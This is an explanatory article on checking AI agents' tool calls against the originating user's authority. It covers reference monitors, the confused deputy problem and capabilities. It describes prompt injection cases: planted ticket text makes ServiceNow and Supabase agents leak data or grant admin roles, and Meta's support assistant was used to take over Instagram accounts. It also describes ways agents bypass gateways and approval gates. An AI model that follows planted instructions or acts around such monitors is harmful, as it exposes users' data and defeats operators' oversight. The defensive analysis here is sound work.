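# Checking every tool call of an AI agent against the authority of the person it acts for

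## What a reference monitor is, and who an agent acts for

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software, such as searching files, querying a database, sending a message or running a command. Organisations often give an agent its own account with wide access, then let many people send it requests. A reference monitor, a much older idea from operating system security, is a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program, and allows only what the access rules permit. Researchers have recently begun to put such monitors in front of agents. Much of the difficulty is in deciding whose rights to check, because the account an agent acts through often doesn't belong to the person who requested the action.

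### One turn of the agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model outputs a structured request for one of them, known as a tool call, and other code runs the operation. The harness is the ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls.

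*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such turn in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions, a note on the working directory and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model responds with a call to a tool named "shell", containing a command that prints the README. Nothing happens on the user's machine until the harness reads the call and runs the command. The harness then appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call, which may be hundreds of tool calls later.

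Nearly all of this is conventional software. People can read and test the code that assembles the prompt, parses the call, starts the process and holds the passwords. Only the choice of the next call comes from the model, and people can't predict that choice by reading the source code. An obvious time for a check is therefore after the model produces its output and before the harness acts on it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) take this moment as their unit of analysis and treat the model's output as an input to the access decision, not as the decision itself.

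The developer does not always control the gap, though. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. The application usually learns of those calls after they have finished, so a check inside its loop comes too late. In Codex, the sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a command can touch) covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, have to enforce their own limits.

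Each new prompt in the loop contains the conversation so far, so the user's words, the output of earlier calls and the text of downloaded web pages all reach the model as one sequence. Any of it can influence the next call, including instructions that a stranger has planted in a document. When the sequence grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one. A transcript like this is a poor place to record who has permitted what, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that systems hold authorisation as durable state outside the prompt.

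### Anderson's three requirements

The reference monitor entered computer security through *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was to keep outsiders away from the machine, but the report dealt with a user who already has a legitimate account and writes programs to reach data beyond his clearance. Its main requirement is to limit what a program can reach to whatever an outside authority has granted "the user on whose behalf the program is executed". Checking a program against its user's rights was therefore part of the idea from the start, although it now looks like a special demand on AI agents.

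Anderson sets out the access rules as a matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell lists the operations the subject may perform on the object. The reference monitor is the principle that the system compares every reference with such a list. Anderson calls the hardware and software that do the comparing the "reference validation mechanism", but later writers mostly call them a reference monitor too.

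The mechanism "must be tamper proof", "must always be invoked", and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", with some assurance that those tests are complete.

Anderson uses the HIS 635 mainframe and its operating system, GCOS III, to show why a reference monitor must check every access. If one route is unchecked, everything reachable through it is unprotected. The hardware had a kind of monitor, a bounds register that held the limits of a user program's own memory and blocked any direct reference outside them. But to read from a disk or write to a printer, a user program had to call the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran in a state in which the hardware suspended the bounds check. While the supervisor worked for a user program, it was in effect an extension of that user, without that user's limits.

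Even if the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, it was too large to verify. With supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to establish that it made the right decision in every case. As evidence of tampering, Anderson cites the penetration exercises that had already succeeded against GCOS III. If a user can alter the mechanism, its other merits no longer matter, because the altered version may approve anything.

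An agent's harness with a powerful account of its own is in roughly the same position as the GCOS supervisor, because it works for a user and can access more than the user can. Anderson also describes an easier case, in which a machine of the same family could host a secure query system, provided that the query software checked every reference to the database and its users could not write programs. (The builders and maintainers still had to be trustworthy, since any of them could leave a trapdoor.) An agent with a handful of narrow tools resembles the query system. An agent with a shell is much closer to a system whose users can write programs, because one permitted command can trigger any number of further accesses. *Kairos* (2026), which places a monitor lower down, at the boundary between the agent's environment and everything else, makes the related objection that monitors at the point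 of tool dispatch observe only the actions an agent declares.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned Anderson's requirement of constant invocation into a general design principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They say designers should be sceptical of schemes that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. By this standard, one approval at the start of a long agent run does not cover later calls. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is unusually hard with agents.

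### What has to be trusted

The trusted computing base of a system is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security claim to hold. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes it as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, set apart from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security.

The main goal in monitoring an agent is to keep the model out of the trusted computing base. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language with a monitor for agents, shares this goal and aims to block calls that violate the policy even when the agent deliberately proposes them. The agent can submit calls for execution but cannot change the policy or issue approvals. If a system instead relies on prompt instructions that tell the model to refuse certain requests from certain people, the model is inside the trusted computing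 base. Anderson's requirement of complete analysis then cannot be met, because nobody can test a large language model on every possible input.

Access control also separates the enforcement point, which sits in the path of the call and can stop it, from the decision point, which applies the policy and returns an answer. They may be one program or two on different machines. For example, a harness could hold each call, send a description of it to a company-wide policy service, and act on the reply. Either point can fail even when the other works, because the agent may have a route to the tool that bypasses the enforcement point, or the policy may contain a mistaken rule.

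The separation helps to keep the trusted part small. Lampson and colleagues observe that collecting the evidence for an access decision may involve searching databases and contacting distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can check that the evidence justifies access. With the right organisation, only the checking algorithm, the encryption and its keys need to be trusted. *DelegateGuard* (2026) uses a similar design. Its monitor checks each proposed tool call, memory write or message between agents against a table of grants, and treats the model's output as advisory. A monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written, however, and it still depends on other components. In an example from *Agenra*, a compromised directory returns a wrong address, and the message goes to the wrong place even though the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.

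### Principals and layers of authority

Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity accountable for what a running program does. It often corresponds to a person, but not always one to one. Someone in charge of valuable records might use a separate principal for unrelated work, to prevent accidents. A committee might share a principal that its members can use only when all of them agree. For agents, a workable definition of a principal is a person or organisation whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit.

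Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties around an agent in five layers:

- The user makes the request, and legitimate authority starts here.
- The operator is the organisation that configures the agent, picks its tools and supplies its credentials.
- The main agent breaks the task down and proposes tool calls.
- Sub-agents are further model-driven workers that the main agent starts for parts of the task, sometimes with credentials and memory of their own.
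- The tool is the database, mailbox or other service that finally acts.

They call all five layers principals. It is clearer to keep that word for the user and the operator, who can answer for what happens, and to treat the other layers as software that passes authority along. That authority should narrow as it passes down. A sub-agent that only has to summarise a document does not need the right to edit it. The tool, for which an email inbox is the standard example, is both what is being protected and a source of text that goes back up to the model.

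The originating principal of a tool call is the principal whose request that call serves. If an employee asks an assistant for a summary and the assistant starts a sub-agent that reads a file, the employee is still the originating principal of the file access.

Authentication establishes who an agent acts for, and authorisation establishes what that person may do. Lampson and colleagues reduce them to two questions: "Who said this?" and "Who is trusted to access this?" On a single computer, the operating system can easily answer the first, because it keeps track of which principal is responsible for each process. The answer gets less certain when a request passes through several machines, and Lampson and colleagues suggest that the system might then report "Abadi working through a remote machine" instead of "Abadi". An agent makes the path longer still. When a database receives a call with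 the agent's valid credential, it authenticates a piece of software, and the call may not identify the person behind it. Anderson treated the positive identification of all users at all times as a precondition, outside the reference monitor concept, so an agent framework has to supply it.

### Whose row of the matrix

In Anderson's matrix, the entry M[s, x] is the set of operations that subject s may perform on object x. Suppose agent a proposes operation o on object x on behalf of a person p, the originating principal. A monitor that checks the agent's rights allows the call if o is in M[a, x], while one that checks the person's rights allows it only if o is in M[p, x].

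Suppose a firm gives its assistant an account that can maintain all personnel records.

| Subject | Intern's record | Director's record |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's account | read, write | read, write |
| Personnel officer | read, write | read, write |
| Intern | read | none |

Suppose the intern asks the assistant for the director's salary. If the monitor checks the assistant's row of permissions, it allows the call and the intern learns the figure, but if it checks the intern's row, it refuses. The first outcome is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program to do it with the program's own authority. Classical time-sharing systems mostly avoided the choice between rows because they marked each running program with an unforgeable label for its user and gave it that user's rights. An agent that runs under its own account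 no longer carries the label of the user it acts for.

The row of the originating principal, here the user, must permit an action, but further limits can also apply. For example, an operator may forbid deletions through the assistant even for people who could delete the same file by hand.

Current practice tends towards using the agent's row. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably trace each consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated and let people contest it afterwards. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST propose a project that would enforce access decisions "based on the identity of the AI agent or software systems". Their draft lists linking user identities to agents as a separate item, to support delegation controls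 and accountability. They also ask the public, among other questions, how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

### One user, many users, one conversation

How hard it is to find p depends on how people share the agent.

When an agent has only one user, p, the person it acts for, never changes. The simplest example is a developer running a coding agent on a laptop under their own account. The agent's row in the access matrix is the same as the user's, and the operating system's existing checks already keep the agent within the user's rights. But those checks cannot detect whether a call serves the user's request or an instruction hidden in a file, or whether the task needs nearly all of the user's authority.

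When a help-desk assistant holds a separate conversation with each employee, p differs between conversations but stays constant within each. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar arrangement for programs that share a processor. The supervisor keeps a table of each program's memory limits, loads the right entry when that program runs, and stores the table where no user program can change it. A harness can likewise keep a table that ties each conversation to an authenticated user. This table becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a wrong entry gives one employee another's rights. The model must also be unable to change it. If the tool takes the user's name from an argument that the model fills in, a sentence in the prompt may be enough to change that name.

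The hardest case is many users in one shared context, such as an agent in a team's chat channel. Messages from several people enter the same prompt, so p can change from one call to the next, and a table of conversations no longer identifies it. Say a manager asks the agent to look up next year's budget, and an intern then writes "send the summary to the supplier". The email serves the intern's request, but it carries data that the agent obtained on the manager's authority. The intern could also ask what the budget is. The figures are already in the context, so the model can repeat them without a tool call, and a monitor that checks only tool calls would miss the disclosure. Booth and colleagues list a version of this problem among their open questions: how to determine whether users may see a response that an agent has put together from several sources. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a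 protection system must guard the association between a user and the label on that user's running program as carefully as it guards the access rules. A single label is not enough in a shared channel, because one running program has several users at once.

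## How agents come to use the wrong authority

A program that serves several people can use the wrong person's permission even when its code works as the programmers intended. This problem, called the confused deputy, is older than language models. It got its name from a case involving a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions.

### The compiler and the billing file

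*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an event at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. Customers could run a compiler kept in a directory called SYSX, and could name a file for its optional debugging output.

Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory, whoever was running it.

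SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing information with the debugging output.

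Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared in the directory. A list of forbidden file names in front of an agent's tools has the same weakness.

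The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. To notice this in advance, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it was unclear what they should have done.

### Ambient authority

The compiler ran with two sets of permissions, one from the customer and one from its own licence. When it asked to open a file, the operating system allowed it if either set covered the file. But each of the compiler's two jobs needed a narrower test. It should have been able to write statistics only to files that the licence covered, and debugging output only to files that the customer could write. The licence covered the billing file, BILL, but the customer could not write to it. The combined test therefore let the compiler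 write debugging output to BILL, which the correct test would have refused.

The compiler could not request the correct test, because a request to open a file had no place to specify which permission it relied on. This is ambient authority, which is permission that takes effect because of who is running, without the request specifying whose permission it uses. An agent with a single service account is a plain example, because every tool call carries the same credential, whether the call serves an intern, a director or a nightly maintenance job. A harness that tries each of several credentials until one works is no better, since it recreates Tymshare's combined test.

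Tymshare first tried to fix this by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. If the compiler asked to open BILL under the customer's authority, the request would correctly fail. Hardy reports that this soon became complicated, because some applications needed more than two authorities and some authority had nothing to do with files. The changes spread through the system, and the rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

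A monitor that checks each tool call against the rights of the originating principal is a later version of the hat switch. The important change is that ordinary code outside the model has to choose which authority to use. The Tymshare compiler could choose for itself because its programmers knew which authority each line of code needed. If a language model chose, any text in its prompt could influence the choice. Hardy's complaint about complexity still applies, because a company's agent may act for hundreds of employees as well as for the operator, and the files, mailboxes and payment systems it uses may each have their own permission rules.

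### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the confused deputy as a condition on a graph. The nodes are users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself. A set R contains the pair (s, t) if s has permission to access or influence t. The failure occurs when an agent's action accesses a target for which

(user, target) is not in R, but (agent, target) is in R,

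where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In the notation of the access matrix, operation o is missing from M[p, x] and present in M[a, x], and the call goes through anyway.

Their example resembles the intern's request for the director's salary. An employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The agent has access because it also performs administrative tasks, so the query can go through without anyone tricking the model. The employee may not even realise that the request is improper.

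A login check alone does not prevent this. Siu and colleagues formally define their general test for the source of an instruction as whether the source is authenticated, and the employee passes that test. A monitor must also look up what this particular employee may do. For that it needs more detailed entries than their graph contains, because a pair in R shows only that access exists, while a real policy may let someone read a record but not change it.

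The condition also depends on choosing p carefully. If p were always the person who started the program, the condition would rule out even the Tymshare compiler's writes to its statistics file, STAT. The compiler made those writes under its licence during a run that a customer had started, and the customer's rights played no part in them. Yet the writes were legitimate, because they served Tymshare. An agent that adds an entry to its operator's audit log is in the same position. The monitor therefore has to identify whose request each call serves, and that is not always the person who started the program.

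In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the person who builds an agent (the maker) can connect a tool with their own credentials. When a colleague uses the agent, the tool then runs under the maker's account. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the colleague might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Administrators can instead require each user to sign in, but agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because nobody is present to sign in. This is one reason organisations give agents broad accounts of their own.

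### When the user has the right but did not ask

In the salary example, a person asks for something they aren't allowed to have. An agent can also use the wrong authority when its user has the necessary permission but the request comes from someone else. For example, a stranger plants an instruction in an email, the agent reads the email for its user, and the model follows the instruction with the user's permissions.

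*Escalation* and *hijacking* need separate names because they need different defences. In escalation, the agent does something for its user that the user has no right to do. In hijacking, the agent uses a right that its user does have to do something the user did not request. Writers often call both confused deputies, with some justification, because in both cases someone without authority benefits from a program that has it.

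Surapani and colleagues give an example that can be read either way. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One of the messages contains text that requests a payment. The agent hands the request to a sub-agent for finance, without passing on the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. They do not say whether the user was allowed to make payments, and that decides whether a check of the user's rights would help. Suppose the agent's own account can pay, and compare two users:

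| Who asked for the summary | May this person pay? | Monitor checks the agent's rights | Monitor checks the user's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | no | payment goes through | monitor refuses |
| Finance manager | yes | payment goes through | payment goes through |

Neither user asked for a payment. When the agent is working for the clerk, the monitor blocks the payment because the clerk isn't allowed to make one, whether the request came from the planted text or from the clerk. When the agent is working for the finance manager, the operation is in M[p, x], so a monitor that checks only that entry allows it.

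A monitor that checks the user's rights still limits the damage from hijacking, because the attacker can get no more than the user could. That may be very little if the user is an intern and nearly everything if the user is an administrator. Surapani and colleagues describe the attacker as the effective initiator of the action, who borrows the user's authority. They conclude that the severity depends on how much authority is available at that moment rather than on how sophisticated the planted text is.

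According to Siu and colleagues, indirect prompt injection occurs when the model follows at least one input from an unauthenticated source as an instruction and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. An agent that follows a website recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F meets only the first part of this condition if the user asked it to follow the recipe. An email-summarising agent that obeys a message telling it to send all customer data to an outside address meets both parts.

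A monitor needs far more information to detect hijacking than to detect escalation. It can detect escalation from the user's identity and an entry in a table, but to detect hijacking it would need to establish which text caused the model to propose the call, where that text came from, and whether the call serves the user's purpose. Siu and colleagues represent these three checks as "oracle functions", which are idealised to always return the right answer, and say that real systems can only approximate them.

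The limits of the task can make up for some of the missing knowledge. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an external address. Most employees are allowed to look up their own salary, so a check of the user's rights alone would probably allow the lookup. The monitor in the example can refuse it without recognising the text as an attack, because the task covered only reading that week's calendar and the request came from untrusted content.

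This works well when the task is narrow. If the finance manager had asked the agent to pay all invoices that were due, payment would have been part of the task, and a planted line could have changed the account number. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a shopping assistant finds an instruction on a recipe page to use a particular payment method. The user wanted the purchase, but a stranger chose how to pay. They treat this as a violation when they discuss sources, yet their combined formula would allow it, because it permits an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. To catch such a case, a monitor has to track where each argument of a call came from, which is one reason to attach labels to data.

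### Cases from 2025 and 2026

A disclosure about ServiceNow shows that an agent can be hijacked even on a platform that already uses the right person's permissions. Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets and other records. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni set up several of its Now Assist agents so that only an administrator could use them. He then created a second account that could file tickets but could not read other people's. He used this account to file a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that might read it.

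When the administrator had an agent process the ticket, the agent followed the planted instructions, which were to find other agents for any step it could not do itself. The platform let agents on the same team call each other by default. The contents of a restricted ticket ended up in the second account's ticket, where its user could read them. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give an account the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

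The agents ran with the rights of the user who started the interaction, which AppOmni describes as the default. The administrator was entitled to read one ticket and edit the other, so a monitor that checked each call against the administrator's rights would have approved them all. ServiceNow responded that the system works as intended (The Hacker News, 2025), and it made its documentation clearer about the risks. The response is fair as to whose permissions the agents use, but it leaves customers to prevent hijacking through their own settings. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, found that the attack succeeds only when tools run without human approval. It recommends human review for tools that change records or send email, and putting harmless and powerful agents in separate teams.

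A similar case earlier in 2025 involved the database company Supabase, which publishes a server that lets coding agents query a database through the Model Context Protocol. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes a scenario from General Analysis, which found the problem. A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects to the database in a role that is exempt from row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user may see. One of the tickets contains instructions from a customer. The agent follows them, reading private data and writing it into the ticket, where the customer can see it.

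The agent was working for the developer, and a developer who administers a database can usually read all of it. If this developer could, a check of the developer's rights would have allowed every query, and the failure was hijacking, even though the agent's powerful database role gave it far more access than any customer had. If the same request had come from a support worker entitled to see only a few customers' rows, the role would also have made escalation possible.

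In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objects to the word "bypass", saying that row-level security stays fully enforced and that the server may operate at a higher privilege, as it did here. Both descriptions can be true, because a database can enforce its rules correctly and still exempt some roles from them. Supabase also says there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way.

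Supabase tried to fix the problem by wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to follow commands inside them, and it experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and the company came to advise never connecting agents to production data. In its documentation for the server, Supabase recommends read-only mode by default, in which queries run as a database user that cannot write. This would have kept the agent from copying data into the ticket, but it restricts the agent equally for everyone, and a hijacked agent could still read private data and disclose it by some other route.

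Both of those cases were demonstrations by researchers, but a 2026 attack on Instagram affected real accounts. According to The Decoder, attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to change the email address on someone else's account, and the assistant sent the confirmation code and a password reset link to the attackers' address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, says the company discovered the vulnerability in its "AI-assisted account recovery system" on 31 May. Meta said 20,225 people were potentially affected. SecurityWeek notes that the true figure could be smaller, since the rightful owners may have made some of the password resets themselves.

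This was escalation because the attackers had no right to the accounts, but the support system could reset the passwords. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that the tool worked as intended, and that a bug in a separate code path left the email address without proper verification. If that is right, the fault was in conventional software rather than the table of permissions, and a better model would not have fixed it. A monitor that looks up the requester's rights also needs reliable evidence of who the requester is.

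### Joining the name to the right

Hardy proposed replacing the permission system with one based on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. Tymshare's staff would have given the compiler a capability for STAT, the customer would have supplied another for the debugging output, and the compiler would have used each for its own job. Knowing the name of BILL would not have given the customer a capability for it, and the compiler's capability for STAT would not have covered any other file in the directory.

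The billing file was lost because the old system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to decide whether it could. A capability does both, so nobody can designate a file without also supplying the right to use it. The system must still prevent programs from forging or bypassing capabilities, but it no longer has to work out whose permission a request relies on.

Hardy also reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because a single mechanism replaced many special ones. He draws on KeyKOS, the capability-based operating system from Key Logic, where he was a senior architect, but gives no measurements.

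An agent's harness could store the capabilities and show the model only a short reference to each. When the intern asks for the director's salary, the harness has a capability for the intern's own record but none for the director's. The model can write "director's record" in a tool call, but those words grant no authority, so the escalation fails.

Capabilities also limit hijacking, because they can be narrower than the user's rights. Alongside the confused deputy, Hardy mentions the Trojan horse, a program that abuses the authority its user lends it. At Tymshare, a customer who ran the compiler lent it all of the customer's authority. With capabilities, the customer could have lent it access to a single output file. Similarly, a finance manager who wants a summary of invoices could give the agent a capability to read the inbox and none to make payments, so the agent could not carry out a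 planted request for payment.

Surapani and colleagues say that the confused deputy "cannot arise" under a strict capability discipline, in which a component can use only the references it holds. They found no agent framework that enforces this discipline from the user down to the tool, and they warn that a capability as broad as "email API" still grants too much. Even with narrow capabilities, their claim depends on the program using each one for the right party. Hardy's compiler, given capabilities, would have used them correctly because its programmers could write fixed code that sent the statistics to one place and the debugging output to another. A language model has no such code and chooses which reference to use by reading its prompt.

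Suppose a manager and an intern share an agent in a team channel. The manager has given it a capability for next year's budget, and the intern has given it one for a travel report. The intern asks for "the summary", and the model calls the reading tool with the budget capability. The capability is genuine and the call specifies exactly which authority it uses, but that authority is the manager's, so the intern gets to see the budget. The model might have misunderstood an ambiguous request, or it might have followed an instruction that someone planted in the travel report.

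Because the model can choose from everything that either person supplied, the agent is again subject to Tymshare's combined test, in which permission from either source is enough. The harness could prevent this by making available, for each call, only the capabilities of the person the call serves, but it would have to identify that person without relying on the model's judgement. It could also run a separate copy of the model for each person, each with its own prompt, and give up the shared conversation. If everyone keeps using the same prompt, anything the model has read with the manager's capability stays in that prompt after the capability is withdrawn.

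## Placing the monitor where the agent can neither avoid nor alter it

An agent's action passes through several pieces of software before it takes effect, and a monitor could sit at any of them. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to email next year's budget to a supplier. The model proposes a call to a mail tool. The harness reads the call and passes it on, perhaps through a gateway, which is a separate service that carries tool traffic. A program opens the budget file and sends a request over the network, and the mail service delivers the message. A monitor would receive something different at each point:

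| Place | What the monitor receives | Whether it can identify the employee | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool name, recipient, attachment | Yes, if the harness ties the conversation to a login | Whatever a script or a remote tool does once the call has started |
| Gateway | The same call, as a message | Only if the harness passes on proof of who the employee is | Built-in tools and direct connections |
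| Network exit | The destination, and the content if the monitor can decrypt it | Rarely | Changes to local files |
| System calls | Files opened, programs started, addresses contacted | Usually only the operating system account | What a remote service does with a request |
| Mail service | The complete request | Only if the credential names the employee | Copies of the budget that leave by another route |

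### Inside the harness

A monitor inside the harness has the most context. It receives the tool's name and arguments as separate fields, and the harness can look up which user the conversation belongs to. A monitor there can tell a read from an update and restrict the arguments that determine how much data a call touches, as Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare.

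*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) adds a check of this kind to 14 agent frameworks without changing the agents' code. Its firewall patches the libraries that connect an agent to a model. When a model's response contains a tool call, the patched library pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate checking service. The service extracts the text from the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks. It then applies the operator's policies and allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes for a person to review.

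Over 1,000 calls, the check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model usually takes at least a second to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. The firewall wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues built from known techniques, though they warn that new variants may get through.

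The firewall checks for dangerous content, but none of its three stages checks the user's rights. An intern's ordinary query for the director's salary matches no attack pattern. To refuse it, the operator would have to add a policy that takes the user's identity as an input. The firewall also misses any call that a program makes without the patched library.

A check must refuse whenever it can't reach a valid decision. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) built a monitor that compares payments with a limit. An early version allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in programming, because the test "greater than the limit" is always false for that value. The corrected version requires a finite number within the permitted range and refuses the payment if any error occurs.

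A monitor in the harness also depends on how the framework schedules its work. Many frameworks offer an approval gate, which pauses the agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that needed no model. Five have a gate that comes before the action, and in all five, while one action waited at the gate, another action in the same step went ahead. An email from a parallel branch could therefore be sent before the person clicked "reject". In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 effects that ran alongside the gate in the same step happened during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps did.

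Khan calls this a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what the frameworks do, and leaves open whether each case is a bug. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that must approve each side effect individually. The gate blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond per write, but its protection depends on every side effect passing through it.

### A separate gateway

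A gateway makes the decision in another process, often on another machine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) suits this arrangement because every framework sends its tool requests in the same form, so one gateway can handle them all. *GatewayBench* (2026), a comparison of seven MCP gateways, describes them as the one endpoint between an agent and its tool servers. But the protocol does not require a gateway, and *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that the specification does not require the program hosting an agent to run a safety check before a call.

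*Causality Laundering* (2026) evaluates its own MCP proxy, ARM, against Anderson's three requirements. The proxy runs in a separate process from the model, which supports the claim that the agent cannot tamper with it. People can test its four layers of fixed rules one at a time, which makes it easier to verify. The claim that the agent always invokes it is weaker, because it holds only if the proxy is the sole connection to the tools.

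The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, and it decides whether to allow a tool call based on the role of the user who sent the latest verified message. In tests with two agent runtimes, Kodathala left the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, and the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without consulting the gateway.

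Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A program can scan the agent's configuration and raise an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. The operator can put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. Or the gateway can keep all the passwords and keys and use them only for calls it has approved, so a tool that bypasses the gateway can't log in to anything. The third remedy works even if somebody overlooks a route around the gateway, as long as that route leads to something that requires a login.

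The gateway blocked every dangerous call that 15 models attempted on behalf of a user without the owner's rights. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from a rule that denies those tools to such users. A banking test of hijacking was more informative, because the planted instructions reached an agent working for the legitimate account holder. Checking the user's identity therefore could not separate the attack from a real request. A list of known payees blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee.

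This gateway runs on a safer machine than the agent's harness, but by default it only returns a verdict and relies on the harness to enforce it. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards approved calls itself, so a refused call does not go through even if the harness ignores the refusal.

Even a call that passes through a gateway may change afterwards. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports that all 10 harnesses tested, and 10 of 22 MCP servers, altered some calls before execution. One cause was wrapper code that merged pairs of backslashes in shell commands. Of the affected commands, 80.7% ran the wrong action without returning an error. A monitor could therefore approve one command while the shell ran another. Silverlock recommends that the software build the complete request, freeze it, submit it for authorisation and then execute exactly that version.

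### Shells, scripts and browsers

A check on tool calls works well when the tool's name and arguments determine what will happen, as in a call that reads one employee's record. With a shell, the argument is itself a program. The command "python report.py" contains the script's name but not its code, which the agent may have written two calls earlier. A command to run a project's tests executes whatever code contributors put in them.

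Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists 30 design decisions for harnesses and tests them on a harness of his own. One rule is that a harness should approve a shell command without asking only if it can determine exactly what the command means. Joshi marks this rule as unresolved. Even an exact reading of the command would leave the contents of any script it starts unchecked.

Narrow tools can hide effects too. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, describe a tool that checks whether a software patch is well formed, as its description says, but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call and its output look normal, so a monitor that reads only those would miss the deletion. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts tools with system calls, which programs use to ask the operating system to open files or start other programs. System calls have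 a fixed form and specified effects, while tools have natural-language descriptions that may omit side effects.

Browser agents pose a different problem because their tools, such as "click" and "type", are general. *SPIDES* (2026) explains that the same tool may fetch data, send data or place an order, depending on the page. A monitor that receives only "click this button" can't look up the right permission, so *ceLLMate* (2025) checks the web requests that result from clicks. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, one particular request always means "add a login key to this account". The design relies on web developers to supply a map from requests to meanings for each site.

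Control of a whole desktop is broader still. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that the computer-use feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on the user's real desktop, outside the sandbox for shell commands. The user approves each application once per session. The program displays a warning that approving a terminal is equivalent to granting shell access, although the agent can only click there.

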